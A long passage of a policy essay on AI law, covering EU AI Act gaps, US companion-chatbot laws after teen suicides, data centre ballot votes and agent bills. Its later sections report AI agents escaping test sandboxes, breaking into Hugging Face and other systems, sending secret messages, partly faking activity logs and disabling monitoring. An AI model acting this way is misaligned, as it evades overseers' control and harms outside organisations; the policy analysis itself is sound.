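From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans the sale and use of AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent or that make child sexual abuse material, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The ban followed an outcry early in the year over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

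The danger was already known in 2019, when the company Deeptrace counted nearly 15,000 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. Yet the 2021 draft only required people who publish a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. Its drafters were evidently thinking of fakes that deceive their audience, such as a video of a politician appearing to say something outrageous. A label is a sensible remedy for that, but it doesn't help a woman whose colleagues are sharing a nude image of her that they already know is fake.

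This omission is a clearer blind spot than the omission of general-purpose models, because the risk was publicly known and drafters could have used the wording of the 2026 ban from the start. It is also fairly good evidence that the harm drafters imagine as typical can determine the remedy. The omission is partly excusable because criminal law, which is mainly up to the member states, was the more obvious place for such a ban.

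### Agents that escape before they go on sale

The Act never uses the term "AI agent". In summer 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during tests, just as the Commission's AI Office was gaining power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models.

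By October the office had sent both companies formal questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers what happened. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels, says the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when a company places something on the market. A model that breaks out of a test may not be on the market yet. The Act also exempts research and testing before release. That exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the phrase refers to planned trials and poorly fits an agent that reaches the internet by mistake.

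The Commission maintains that the duties of companies with the most advanced models begin with the main training run and last until the model is retired. The drafting history gives this some support. The draft of 28 November 2023 required companies to deal with risks from releasing or using a model. By 6 December negotiators had added risks from a model's "development", and the word is in the final Act. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report that the Act required about an escape from testing in May, which makes sense only if the Act applied then.

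But this argument works best for a model the company later sells. If the company never releases the model in Europe, it is much less clear that the model is a "general-purpose AI model" in the legal sense, since the definition excludes models used for research before release. Withdrawing or recalling such a model from the market would also achieve nothing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin suggested to Soares that regulators might instead restrict a model's access to the internet until its maker had fixed the problem.

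If the lawyers' doubts prove right, this gap will meet the blind-spot test, because negotiators had written down the risk of losing control of a model and could have excluded the largest models from the research exemption. Even then, a wrong idea of what AI is would be an unlikely cause, because the governments had wanted to protect research since Slovenia's 2021 draft, and the exemption did so.

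### Four systems under four definitions

The table applies four definitions to the same systems. The 2017 criteria are the ones the European Parliament used for a "smart robot", and the Californian law is the 2018 act on undisclosed bots. The table also lists the main duties under the two versions of the AI Act, since a system can easily count as AI without anyone having duties because of it.

| | Smart robot (2017) | Bot (California, 2018) | AI Act draft (2021) | Final AI Act |
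|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police licence-plate reader | Probably not | No | Yes, with duties only for some uses | Yes, with duties only for some uses |
| Robot vacuum | Yes | No | Yes, no duties | Usually, no duties |
| Companion chatbot | Probably not | Probably | Yes, must disclose that it is AI | Yes, must disclose; separate duties for the model's maker |
| Coding agent | Probably not | Only with its own account | Yes, usually no duties | Yes, with duties mainly for the model's maker |

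The plate reader has a body and a sensor, but a smart robot must also adapt its behaviour, and the plate reader hardly does because it treats every car the same way. Under both versions of the AI Act, it is AI if it learned to recognise characters from examples. Reading plates alone is not on the list of high-risk police uses. The 2021 list included "crime analytics", meaning software that searches large collections of data for hidden patterns. That might have covered a camera network used to look for suspicious journeys, but Slovenia's draft deleted the entry. The final Act still lists the profiling of people during investigations, which could cover such a network if it profiles drivers.

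A robot vacuum that maps a room and steers around obstacles meets all the 2017 criteria for a smart robot and counts as AI under both versions of the Act. A cheap one that turns when it hits a wall is probably not AI under the final version, which excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. Neither kind normally creates duties under the Act, because AI in a product is high-risk only when the product needs a safety check by an outside body. Of the systems discussed here, the mapping vacuum is the only one that clearly qualified as a smart robot, and the Act regulates it least.

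A companion chatbot has no body unless its server counts as one. It fits California's definition if a court accepts its presence in an app as an "online account". Both versions of the AI Act require disclosure, which is meant to keep people from mistaking the machine for a person, but many people who become attached to a companion chatbot know what it is. The final Act protects them a little more because it bans manipulative techniques that cause significant harm, while the 2021 draft mainly banned subliminal techniques and those that exploit a person's age or disability.

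A coding agent adapts to its surroundings better than the vacuum does, by running its own code and correcting what fails, but it too lacks a body. In California, whether it counts as a bot depends on how the programmer sets it up. An agent with its own account on a code-sharing site is a bot if it writes nearly everything posted from that account, while one that works through the programmer's account may not be. The 2021 draft would have imposed almost no requirements on it, since writing software is not a high-risk use. Under the final Act, the duties fall mainly on whoever made the underlying model, and the strictest apply only to models with systemic risk. Two agents that do the same job can therefore have very different safeguards if one is built on a model above the systemic-risk threshold and the other on a smaller model.

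## Chatbots and data centres, the AI that voters meet

American laws on chatbots followed the deaths of people who had confided in one, while the European rules on general-purpose models grew out of officials' worries about what companies might build with them. In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had talked for six weeks with a chatbot on the app Chai. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with a character on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented personalities. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had licensed its technology. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over their son's conversations with ChatGPT.

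The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) counts 13 such cases by March 2026, most of them brought by parents of children who had harmed themselves or tried to. (The Forum is a data policy think tank partly funded by technology companies.) Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026) reports that Character.AI and Google settled several suits in January, without establishing whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reports that Kentucky then became the first state to sue Character.AI, alleging that the app exposed children to sexual conduct, exploitation and substance abuse.

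ChatGPT had been famous since early 2023, yet the Forum dates legislators' interest in chatbots from 2025. For about two years, lawmakers knew what a chatbot was but passed hardly any laws about them, until they also had a harm to address. The bills follow the lawsuits closely, with rules against features that make users emotionally dependent and rules to make up for missing age checks. The European Parliament had warned about emotional attachment to robots in 2017, before any such deaths, but no law resulted. This fits Kingdon's account of focusing events better than it fits the view that a picture of AI is enough to prompt regulation.

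### What the laws require

California's Senate Bill 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots. A company may not let one talk to users unless it has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The company must refer users who mention suicide to a crisis service. It must also remind minors every three hours that they are not talking to a person, and the chatbot may not send them sexually explicit images. People injured by a violation can sue. Governing magazine reported that the bill had "considerably narrowed" on its way through the legislature and lost at least one early supporter. The news service MLex pointed out that none of the chatbot laws of 2025 required companies to assess risks or pay for audits.

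Other states soon followed. By August 2026, the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 state chatbot laws, 11 of them passed that year. According to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026), twelve state laws deal with companion chatbots. All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to AI and to have a protocol for users who talk about suicide. Ten also add protections for minors.

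California's law was the starting point for only some of these. The Forum describes three ways of defining a companion chatbot:

- California asks what the system is capable of, such as keeping up a social relationship with its user.
- New York asks how it behaves, for instance whether it remembers earlier sessions and raises emotional subjects unprompted.
- The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, asks whether the company designed or marketed it to simulate a relationship.

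These definitions can classify the same product differently. ChatGPT can keep up a friendly relationship for months, so California's definition probably covers it. But OpenAI presents it as an assistant, so a lawyer could argue that it falls outside the other two definitions. ChatGPT is the product in the Raines' lawsuit, so a legislator who pictures an app that sells virtual girlfriends may write a law that doesn't cover one of the chatbots that prompted it. Only 4% of American adults told Pew in 2026 that they used chatbots for companionship, so a narrow definition leaves out most chatbot use.

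| Law or bill | Which chatbots | Main requirements | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Those capable of a social relationship | Suicide protocol, reminders for minors, no explicit images for minors | In force since January 2026 |
| Colorado HB 1263 | Those that simulate human conversation, with exceptions | Estimating users' ages, measures against emotional dependence, no posing as a doctor or lawyer | In force from January 2027 |
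| Hawaii SB 3001 | Those that simulate a lasting relationship in three listed ways | Crisis referrals, a standing notice or hourly reminders for minors, annual reports | In force since July 2026 |
| GUARD Act (federal) | Those designed or marketed for relationships | Age verification | Senate committee approved it in April 2026 |
| New Jersey A5607 | Chatbots in general | Liability without fault, limits on using and keeping chat logs | In an Assembly committee |

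Connecticut's law goes further than most. It forbids companies from offering minors an AI companion if they could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions. In 2025, California's governor had vetoed a bill that took a similar approach. Colorado's law relies partly on what is "technically feasible". Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana Peralta died by suicide after confiding in a chatbot, asked the governor to veto the bill because she thought the phrase deferred too much to companies, according to the Miami Herald's *New Colorado law limits AI chatbot interactions with kids*.

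According to The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026. As introduced in 2025, the bill would have banned AI companions for minors. By August the House had passed a different bill, the KIDS Act, which has its own rules for chatbots that talk to minors.

### Products, not people

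New Jersey's bill, introduced on 5 October 2026, would instead make chatbots consumer products in law (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). AI companies usually call them services or tools. A company could be liable for harm its chatbot does even if it had taken all reasonable care. The bill would cover customer-service and office chatbots as well as companions. It passed its first committee by five votes to one, with one abstention.

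The text comes from a model law by three campaign groups. In the Consumer Federation of America's *The People-First Chatbot Bill*, one of the groups says companies should be responsible for a chatbot as they would be for a charger that starts a fire. Treating the chatbot as a product is nearly the opposite of the European Parliament's "electronic persons". It also has an advantage over the companion laws, because a family would not have to show that a chatbot was meant to be a friend. Causation would still be hard to prove, because a transcript seldom establishes why someone died, whereas a burnt charger is fairly good evidence of what started a fire.

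### Seven per cent of the bills

Chatbots were the largest category of state AI legislation for 2026, according to Pluribus News' *Explosion of companion chatbot bills signals legislator alarm*, but they seem to have been a small share of all AI bills. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that legislators in 48 states had introduced 1,346 AI bills by about the middle of the year. In March the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 bills specifically about chatbots, or 7% of that total. By November its *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) listed about 126 bills in 37 states, or 9%.

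These percentages combine lists that different people compiled by different rules. The Forum includes only bills that define chatbots or apply only to them, so a general bill on AI and children would not count. The law firm Troutman's *AI State Regulatory Frontiers* (2026) gives a much smaller total of about 500 AI bills for the spring, because the firm had stopped tracking subjects such as election deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. The 98 chatbot bills would be about a fifth of that total. Their share is between a fourteenth and a quarter, depending on what counts as an AI bill.

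Laws are a better measure than bills, since any legislator can introduce a bill. Five states passed chatbot laws in 2025, roughly one in twenty of the 100 or so AI measures that the National Conference of State Legislatures counted as adopted by states that year. The 11 laws of 2026 were more than double the 2025 number and equal to about 9% of the chatbot bills introduced. Neither figure suggests that chatbots had displaced other AI topics. Bills in Congress were also spread across many subjects. *Congress's AI bill pile-up* (Constantin, 2026) reports that around the Fourth of July members introduced bills on chatbots for minors, childhood cancer, tax fraud, border surveillance and the labelling of AI-made content, almost none of them likely to pass.

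Legislators also chose chatbots for reasons unrelated to what they thought AI was. President Trump's administration opposed many state AI laws but asked Congress to leave those protecting children alone, according to MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026). That made a law about children and chatbots one of the safest choices for a state legislator who wanted an AI law to survive. Many of the remedies already existed and were, in Kingdon's terms, solutions waiting for another problem. Parental controls, age checks and limits on addictive design all come from the campaign over children's use of social media, and Hawaii's law opens with findings about a $375 million verdict against Meta over its social networks.

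### What Google asked for in Hawaii

Hawaii has an unusually good record of who tried to decide which chatbots a law would cover. The first version of the bill, the Hawaii Legislature's *Relating to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), applied to services that "primarily" simulate human conversation, including systems built into another application or a social media platform. But it also exempted any "feature within another software application" that was not itself a conversational service, which seemed to exclude much of what the definition included. Meta, for example, could say that the chatbot inside Instagram was only a feature of an app for sharing pictures.

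This matters because many people meet chatbots inside something else. In 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots, which appear in Facebook and Instagram, to hold romantic conversations with children. (Meta removed the passage after Reuters asked about it.)

Google supported the bill but asked for changes. Its testimony is in the same file as the Hawaii Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs' *Testimony of the Department of Commerce and Consumer Affairs* (2026). The company wanted to delete the words about built-in systems, which would have removed the text that contradicted the exemption. It argued that the bill should not cover features such as place suggestions from generative AI in Google Maps, or document summaries in Google Docs from Gemini, its chatbot.

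| What Google asked for | What the final law did |
|---|---|
| Delete the words covering built-in systems | Deleted them, along with the exemption for features |
| Delete a separate duty to prevent suicide content | Deleted it, but companies must report on such protocols |
| Delete two notices, including one that the service may not suit minors | Deleted both |
| Cover only people with accounts | Did so |
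| Remind minors every three hours instead of hourly | Kept hourly reminders |
| Stop treating violations as unfair business practices | Kept this, with no right for individuals to sue |
| Wait a year before the law applies | Applied it on signature |

So Google got some of what it wanted, but the table can't show that legislators made any of the changes because Google asked, and others asked for changes too. The state attorney general's office recommended removing a ban on statements to minors that simulate emotional dependence, because it was vague and might violate the right to free speech. The final text omits that ban, which was probably the provision closest to what frightened parents. A trade association, the CCIA (2026), complained that the original definition might cover office software and customer-service tools.

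The Hawaii Legislature's *Conference Committee Rep. No. 95-26* records that the committee dropped the original definition. According to Green (2026), in *Gov. Msg. No. 1350*, the law that the governor signed on 14 July covers an "AI companion", which must be designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking emotional questions unprompted, and sustaining a dialogue on personal matters. The Hawaii Legislature joined these with "and", so a system that lacks any one of them seems to fall outside the law. A companion inside a social network is now covered, which it might not have been before. But Google had testified that it built Gemini to avoid simulating human-like relationships with users under 18, and it could use much the same argument to say that Gemini is not a companion.

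### The same exemptions in other states

Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found in March 2026 that bills in Hawaii, Colorado, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho closely resembled one another. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which critics said could spare Meta and Google. Google had publicly supported three of the bills but did not answer Transformer's questions about its part in writing them. An official at the Chamber of Progress, a trade group that includes Google, had not seen any model bill but said Google was "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with legislators. Four of the six bills became law, Arizona's governor vetoed one, and Nebraska passed chatbot rules in a different bill.

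In June a Republican congresswoman, Mariannette Miller-Meeks, proposed similar rules for the whole country. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Conversational AI Services Act* (2026) has the same six exemptions as Hawaii's first draft, in the same order and often in the same words. Legislators often copy each other's bills, and a shared text was evidently circulating, but the resemblance doesn't establish who wrote it.

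Even so, these bills support the view that interests matter, at least once an issue has reached the agenda. Google could agree that AI companions endanger children and then argue about the word "integrated", without having to persuade anyone that chatbots were harmless or change what legislators meant by AI. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that congressional staff often arrive with only the instruction that their boss wants "to do something on AI". Staff in that position will welcome a draft. Google spent $16.5 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and Meta $26 million, though much of that went on other subjects.

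Picturing AI as a companion also made Google's argument for an exemption easier, because a law aimed at artificial friends has no obvious reason to cover a map. Google was right that hourly warnings in Google Maps would be silly, but a law can exempt Google Maps without exempting Instagram. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* would have exempted features of other software only if they did not encourage emotional dependence and were not part of a social media platform. Chatbots inside social networks therefore count as a blind spot wherever a law left them out, since the risk was public and the wording to cover them was available. Lobbying is a likelier cause of the omission than a mistaken idea of AI, because the first Hawaiian draft had explicitly mentioned social media.

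The laws also put most duties on the company that offers the chatbot, even if another company made the model. Under Hawaii's law, a model's developer is not liable for what a third party's companion chatbot does. Aidgentic, a small firm that builds AI tools for local businesses, objected that it could not fix a model made by OpenAI or Google. A small firm using GPT-3 would have had the same problem under the EU's 2021 draft.

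### Voting on buildings

American voters have also met AI recently in the form of data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count. They sided against the industry in nearly all of them, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution, as Capital B reported in *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026).

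These votes are about AI because the AI boom is why so many companies want to build data centres, but they do not regulate what AI systems do. A data centre uses the same local water whether it trains a model that finds cancers or runs one that flirts with teenagers. Blocking a data centre also does not stop a town's own police or schools from using AI that runs in another state. If enough towns refused, building would become slower and more expensive, and so might AI development, but that would affect all uses of AI alike, along with ordinary computing.

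People have opposed warehouses and power stations for the same reasons that campaigners gave for opposing data centres, so the results need not be a verdict on AI itself. But some people who voted against a data centre may well have been thinking of AI's effect on their jobs or their children, because a local measure was the only question about AI on their ballot.

A zoning rule for data centres could not plausibly have covered biased software or runaway agents, so leaving them out was not an oversight. People can see a data centre from the road and may blame it for a higher electricity bill, which helps explain why data centres attract votes that software does not.

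### When a chatbot does more than talk

The chatbot laws deal with harm that AI does through what it tells people, such as encouraging a boy to hurt himself or persuading a girl that it loves her. Hawaii's law also covers violence against others, but only where a companion chatbot encourages its user to injure someone, so the user would still carry out the act.

Well before the companion laws passed, researchers had warned about AI agents, which carry out acts themselves. Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, argued that systems which pursue goals with little supervision could cause harms that nobody specifically intended. At the end of that year OpenAI published *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), which discussed requiring human approval for risky actions and keeping a reliable way to switch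 agents off. The companion laws require neither, and several exempt the products that most often act by themselves, such as software for developers and tools that businesses use internally.

The omission is reasonable in most of these laws. A bill to protect lonely teenagers is a poor place for rules about hacking, and duties such as hourly reminders that a chatbot is not human would not stop a coding agent from breaking into a company's server. Legislators could also deal with agents in other laws. California's governor signed SB 53, which covers the most advanced models, two weeks before signing the law on companion chatbots.

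A better case is a system that is of both kinds. A companion that can remember a child's secrets may also be able to buy things or send messages on the child's behalf. Hawaii requires tools for parents to manage screen time and account settings, but it does not require a parent's approval before the companion spends money or contacts a stranger. Requiring approval would have added only one sentence to the law and raised fewer free speech objections than rules on what a chatbot may say. Neither lobbying nor constitutional law explains the omission very well, so the picture of AI as a talker may have caused this gap, although nobody seems to have raised the risk with Hawaii's legislators.

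New Jersey's bill is harder to excuse because its sponsors introduced it after the break-ins of summer 2026. It is broad enough to include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, many of which can now act as agents. But the duty that Giella quotes is to ensure that using a chatbot "does not cause injury to a user". If an agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the hospital is not the user. The drafters could have written "any person" instead. Courts often let bystanders sue over dangerous products, so the hospital might still have a claim, but a judge would have to decide whether a duty written for chatbot users also protects bystanders.

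## Agents, and which laws applied when they did harm

When researchers began to warn about agents, most agents barely worked. AutoGPT, a free program released in March 2023, let a language model set itself tasks and carry them out, but it often repeated the same step until someone stopped it. Chan and colleagues had finished their paper on the harms of agentic systems a month earlier. They considered a system more agentic the less people specify how it should reach its goal, the more directly it acts on the world, the more its behaviour serves a goal, and the further ahead it plans. This definition isn't tied to any product, so it covers both travel assistants and programs that break into computers.

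OpenAI's paper that December was more practical. It recommended human approval, an off switch, automatic monitoring, and making each agent traceable to a responsible person. In January 2024 *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and other colleagues, proposed identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs. Legislators therefore had these remedies to choose from more than two years before agents became a political issue.

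Some legislators acted on similar warnings. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required the makers of the largest models to keep a way of shutting them down, hire outside auditors every year and report safety incidents. Its definition of a safety incident began with a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, eight members of Congress from California called the bill's concerns "hypothetical", and some technology executives called them science fiction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

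### An assistant that books hotels

In February 2026, hardly any Americans named agents when Pew asked what AI brought to mind. Four months later, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, published a draft law about them, the AI AGENT Act. His office's announcement, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market* (2026), defines an agent broadly, as a system that perceives its surroundings, makes decisions and acts in pursuit of a goal. But its examples are shopping, social media, personal finance and travel. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* similarly described the bill as protection for people whose agents book trips and shop online.

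Under the bill, an agent would owe its user a duty of loyalty, somewhat like a lawyer's duty to a client. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that an agent, and in effect the company behind it, would have to follow the user's instructions, avoid foreseeable harm, keep records and not exploit the user's data for advertising. Companies would register their agents with the Federal Trade Commission, and large online platforms would then have to give those agents access on the same terms as their users.

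Warner worried most that dominant platforms would shut out rival agents or steer people towards their own products. Goodman (2026), a law professor at Rutgers, thought that truly independent agents could counter the platforms' power by finding people the best deals and getting them past manipulative web design. Warner had been proposing since 2019, before these agents existed, that users should be able to let an outside service manage their social media accounts. In early June 2026 he also told the Treasury that financial agents should owe their users a duty of loyalty, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026).

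The bill does not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. The bill does address harm to others, since it would let platforms cut off a malicious agent, but it describes only agents that act for a customer.

### The break-ins of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, announced that AI agents had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own and had escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability. About 700 of them had taken part, according to a later investigation by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The agents reached some internal data and credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the models it hosts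 for the public.

Other companies then disclosed similar cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. CNN and The Indian Express reported that Meta and Google had confirmed their models had done the same. In September the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

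A duty of loyalty to the user would have done little to restrain the agents in these tests. They had no customer, and the closest thing to a user was the company that had told them to hack something.

### Bills before and after Hugging Face

Sen. Mark Warner formally introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July, the day of OpenAI's disclosure, which left no time to rewrite the bill in response. His office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes the bill as a law for "consumer-facing AI agents" and does not mention Hugging Face. Davis Wright Tremaine writes that Warner cited the break-in when presenting the bill. His office's accompanying booklet, *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), does not mention the break-in either, but Warner may have raised it elsewhere.

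Warner was already addressing another kind of agent in a separate bill from the same package, the Secure AI Development Act, which concerns models that can find and exploit serious software flaws by themselves. It would have the National Security Agency lead compulsory tests of the most advanced models before their public release. This bill fits the break-in better than the first bill does, but not perfectly, because the agents escaped during the kind of test that companies run before release.

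| Bill | First known text | What it mainly covers | Main requirement | Did the sponsors' announcement cite Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | 29 June | Agents that shop, book and manage accounts | Loyalty to users, access to platforms | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Draft dated 13 July | Large companies' most powerful systems | Ability to slow or shut them down | Yes |
| Secure AI Development Act | 21 July | The most advanced models | Government-led tests before release | No |
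| Stop Rogue AI Act | September | Agents inside an organisation's network | Federal standards for finding and controlling them | Yes |

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, cited OpenAI's escaped agents when they announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. But the draft is dated three days before Hugging Face announced anything about the break-in, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026). That draft already covered systems that evade monitoring or interfere with shutdown. Lieu gave a clear statement of the changing picture of AI, describing a move "from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions" in his office's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026).

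An earlier event may have mattered more to Lieu. In April an Anthropic researcher had challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to escape from an isolated system, and it escaped and then went further than asked (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). Lieu also mentioned Mythos's hacking ability in his announcement. After July he mainly argued that the bill had become more urgent, and on 6 August he told CNBC that Congress had to pass it that year (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

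### A driver's licence for agents

By September other legislators were describing agents as dangerous intruders. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and said that "AI agents are running loose in our networks." (Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) gave 3 September as the expected date for the bill, but Gottheimer's announcement is dated the 9th.) The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, write standards for listing the agents on a network, verifying who built and runs them, monitoring them and cutting off their access. Researchers had proposed closely similar measures in 2023 and 2024.

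The bill's standards would be voluntary for most organisations, and only federal agencies and their contractors would come under real pressure to follow them. Gottheimer therefore overstated the bill when he said it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent" (IANS, *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026), since drivers must have a licence. Lawler argued that "a pause is not a safeguard" and did not want anything stricter if it would slow the industry down.

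The standards' list of agents is also more useful to a hospital whose staff have installed some without telling the IT department than it would have been in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI already knew that it was running agents, but it failed to contain them and did not notice they had got out until Hugging Face had caught them. Better monitoring might have helped.

The bill's sponsors may have renamed an existing proposal. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, includes praise from a supporter at the security company Palo Alto Networks for the "AI Agent Standardization and Security Act". If this was the bill's earlier title, the sponsors kept a technical proposal and gave it a more alarming name, as Kingdon would expect after a focusing event. Nobody has published an earlier draft, so they may instead have started writing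 the bill only after the break-in.

The break-in clearly gave sponsors a new argument, but the evidence that it changed their idea of what AI is is much weaker. Warner and Gottheimer have different interests, so the contrast between their bills can't show that either changed his mind. The two bills about dangerous models were ready, or nearly ready, before OpenAI's disclosure.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

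The bills in Congress were not law in July, but California had a law in force. In September 2025, Newsom had signed SB 53, Wiener's narrower replacement for the bill vetoed in 2024. It covers developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and puts most of its duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes OpenAI. It names no type of product, so it applies whether a model is used as a chatbot or an agent.

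Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law recognises four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured.
2. A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.
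3. The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the last could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted that it did. The agents had got around their restrictions, but it was unclear whether they had tried to hide this. It was even harder to show that a break-in that did little damage had materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

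KQED reads the law as excluding safety tests like OpenAI's. Arnold and Llerena's reading is closer to the law's wording, which excludes only a test meant to bring out the deception itself. OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack within a closed environment, not whether they would deceive the company and attack a real one.

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, an official in the Office of Emergency Services, told a state Assembly committee that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the cases at Anthropic and Meta either. But Snow spoke before METR published its findings later that month. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had sent each other secret messages and partly faked their activity logs. This makes it easier to argue that they deceived OpenAI, though the law would still require a greater risk of catastrophe. In October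 OpenAI disclosed that agents in ordinary use inside the company had disabled some of its monitoring. That comes closer to the fourth kind of incident, because no test was under way.

No company is publicly known to have reported an incident under SB 53. One could have done so without the public knowing, because companies report to the state and the first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

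### A blind spot with the right picture

The omission from SB 53 meets the test for a blind spot. Chan and colleagues had described the risk in 2023, but the final law covered it only if somebody was hurt. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Better wording was available in SB 1047, which listed autonomous behaviour as a kind of incident, though only when it increased the risk of serious harm. Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack.

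California's legislators wrote agents into SB 1047, then accepted weaker wording in SB 53 to get the governor's signature. Newsom had objected in his veto message that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give people "a false sense of security", but SB 53 was also limited by size, so pressure from the industry probably explains the weaker wording better. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 it asked California to make SB 53 tougher, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

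How people pictured AI may still have had some influence. A warning that sounds like the plot of a film is easier to dismiss as hypothetical. SB 53 also reflects the idea that harm from AI looks like mass death or a billion dollars of damage, but the first serious case was a burglary in which nobody got hurt.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It gives them only 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). But Arnold and Llerena found that New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words as California. The shorter deadline therefore makes no difference for incidents that fall outside California's definition. All three states adopted that definition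 before anyone had applied it to a real case.

Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027, and from 2028 it will require large developers to have an independent audit every year. This is the first such requirement in any state (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). The audits are required whether or not anyone has died, so they could reveal a badly secured test before anything escapes from it.

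The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows why compulsory audits might be useful. OpenAI let outside researchers in voluntarily, and they agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. If the law required companies to admit auditors, the auditors could more easily insist on examining such things, though this depends on how much the law lets them see. Arnold and Llerena also complain that some state laws restrict what officials can share about models that companies use internally. A regulator in Illinois could then be unable to tell federal officials about a dangerous model.

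### Suing under older laws

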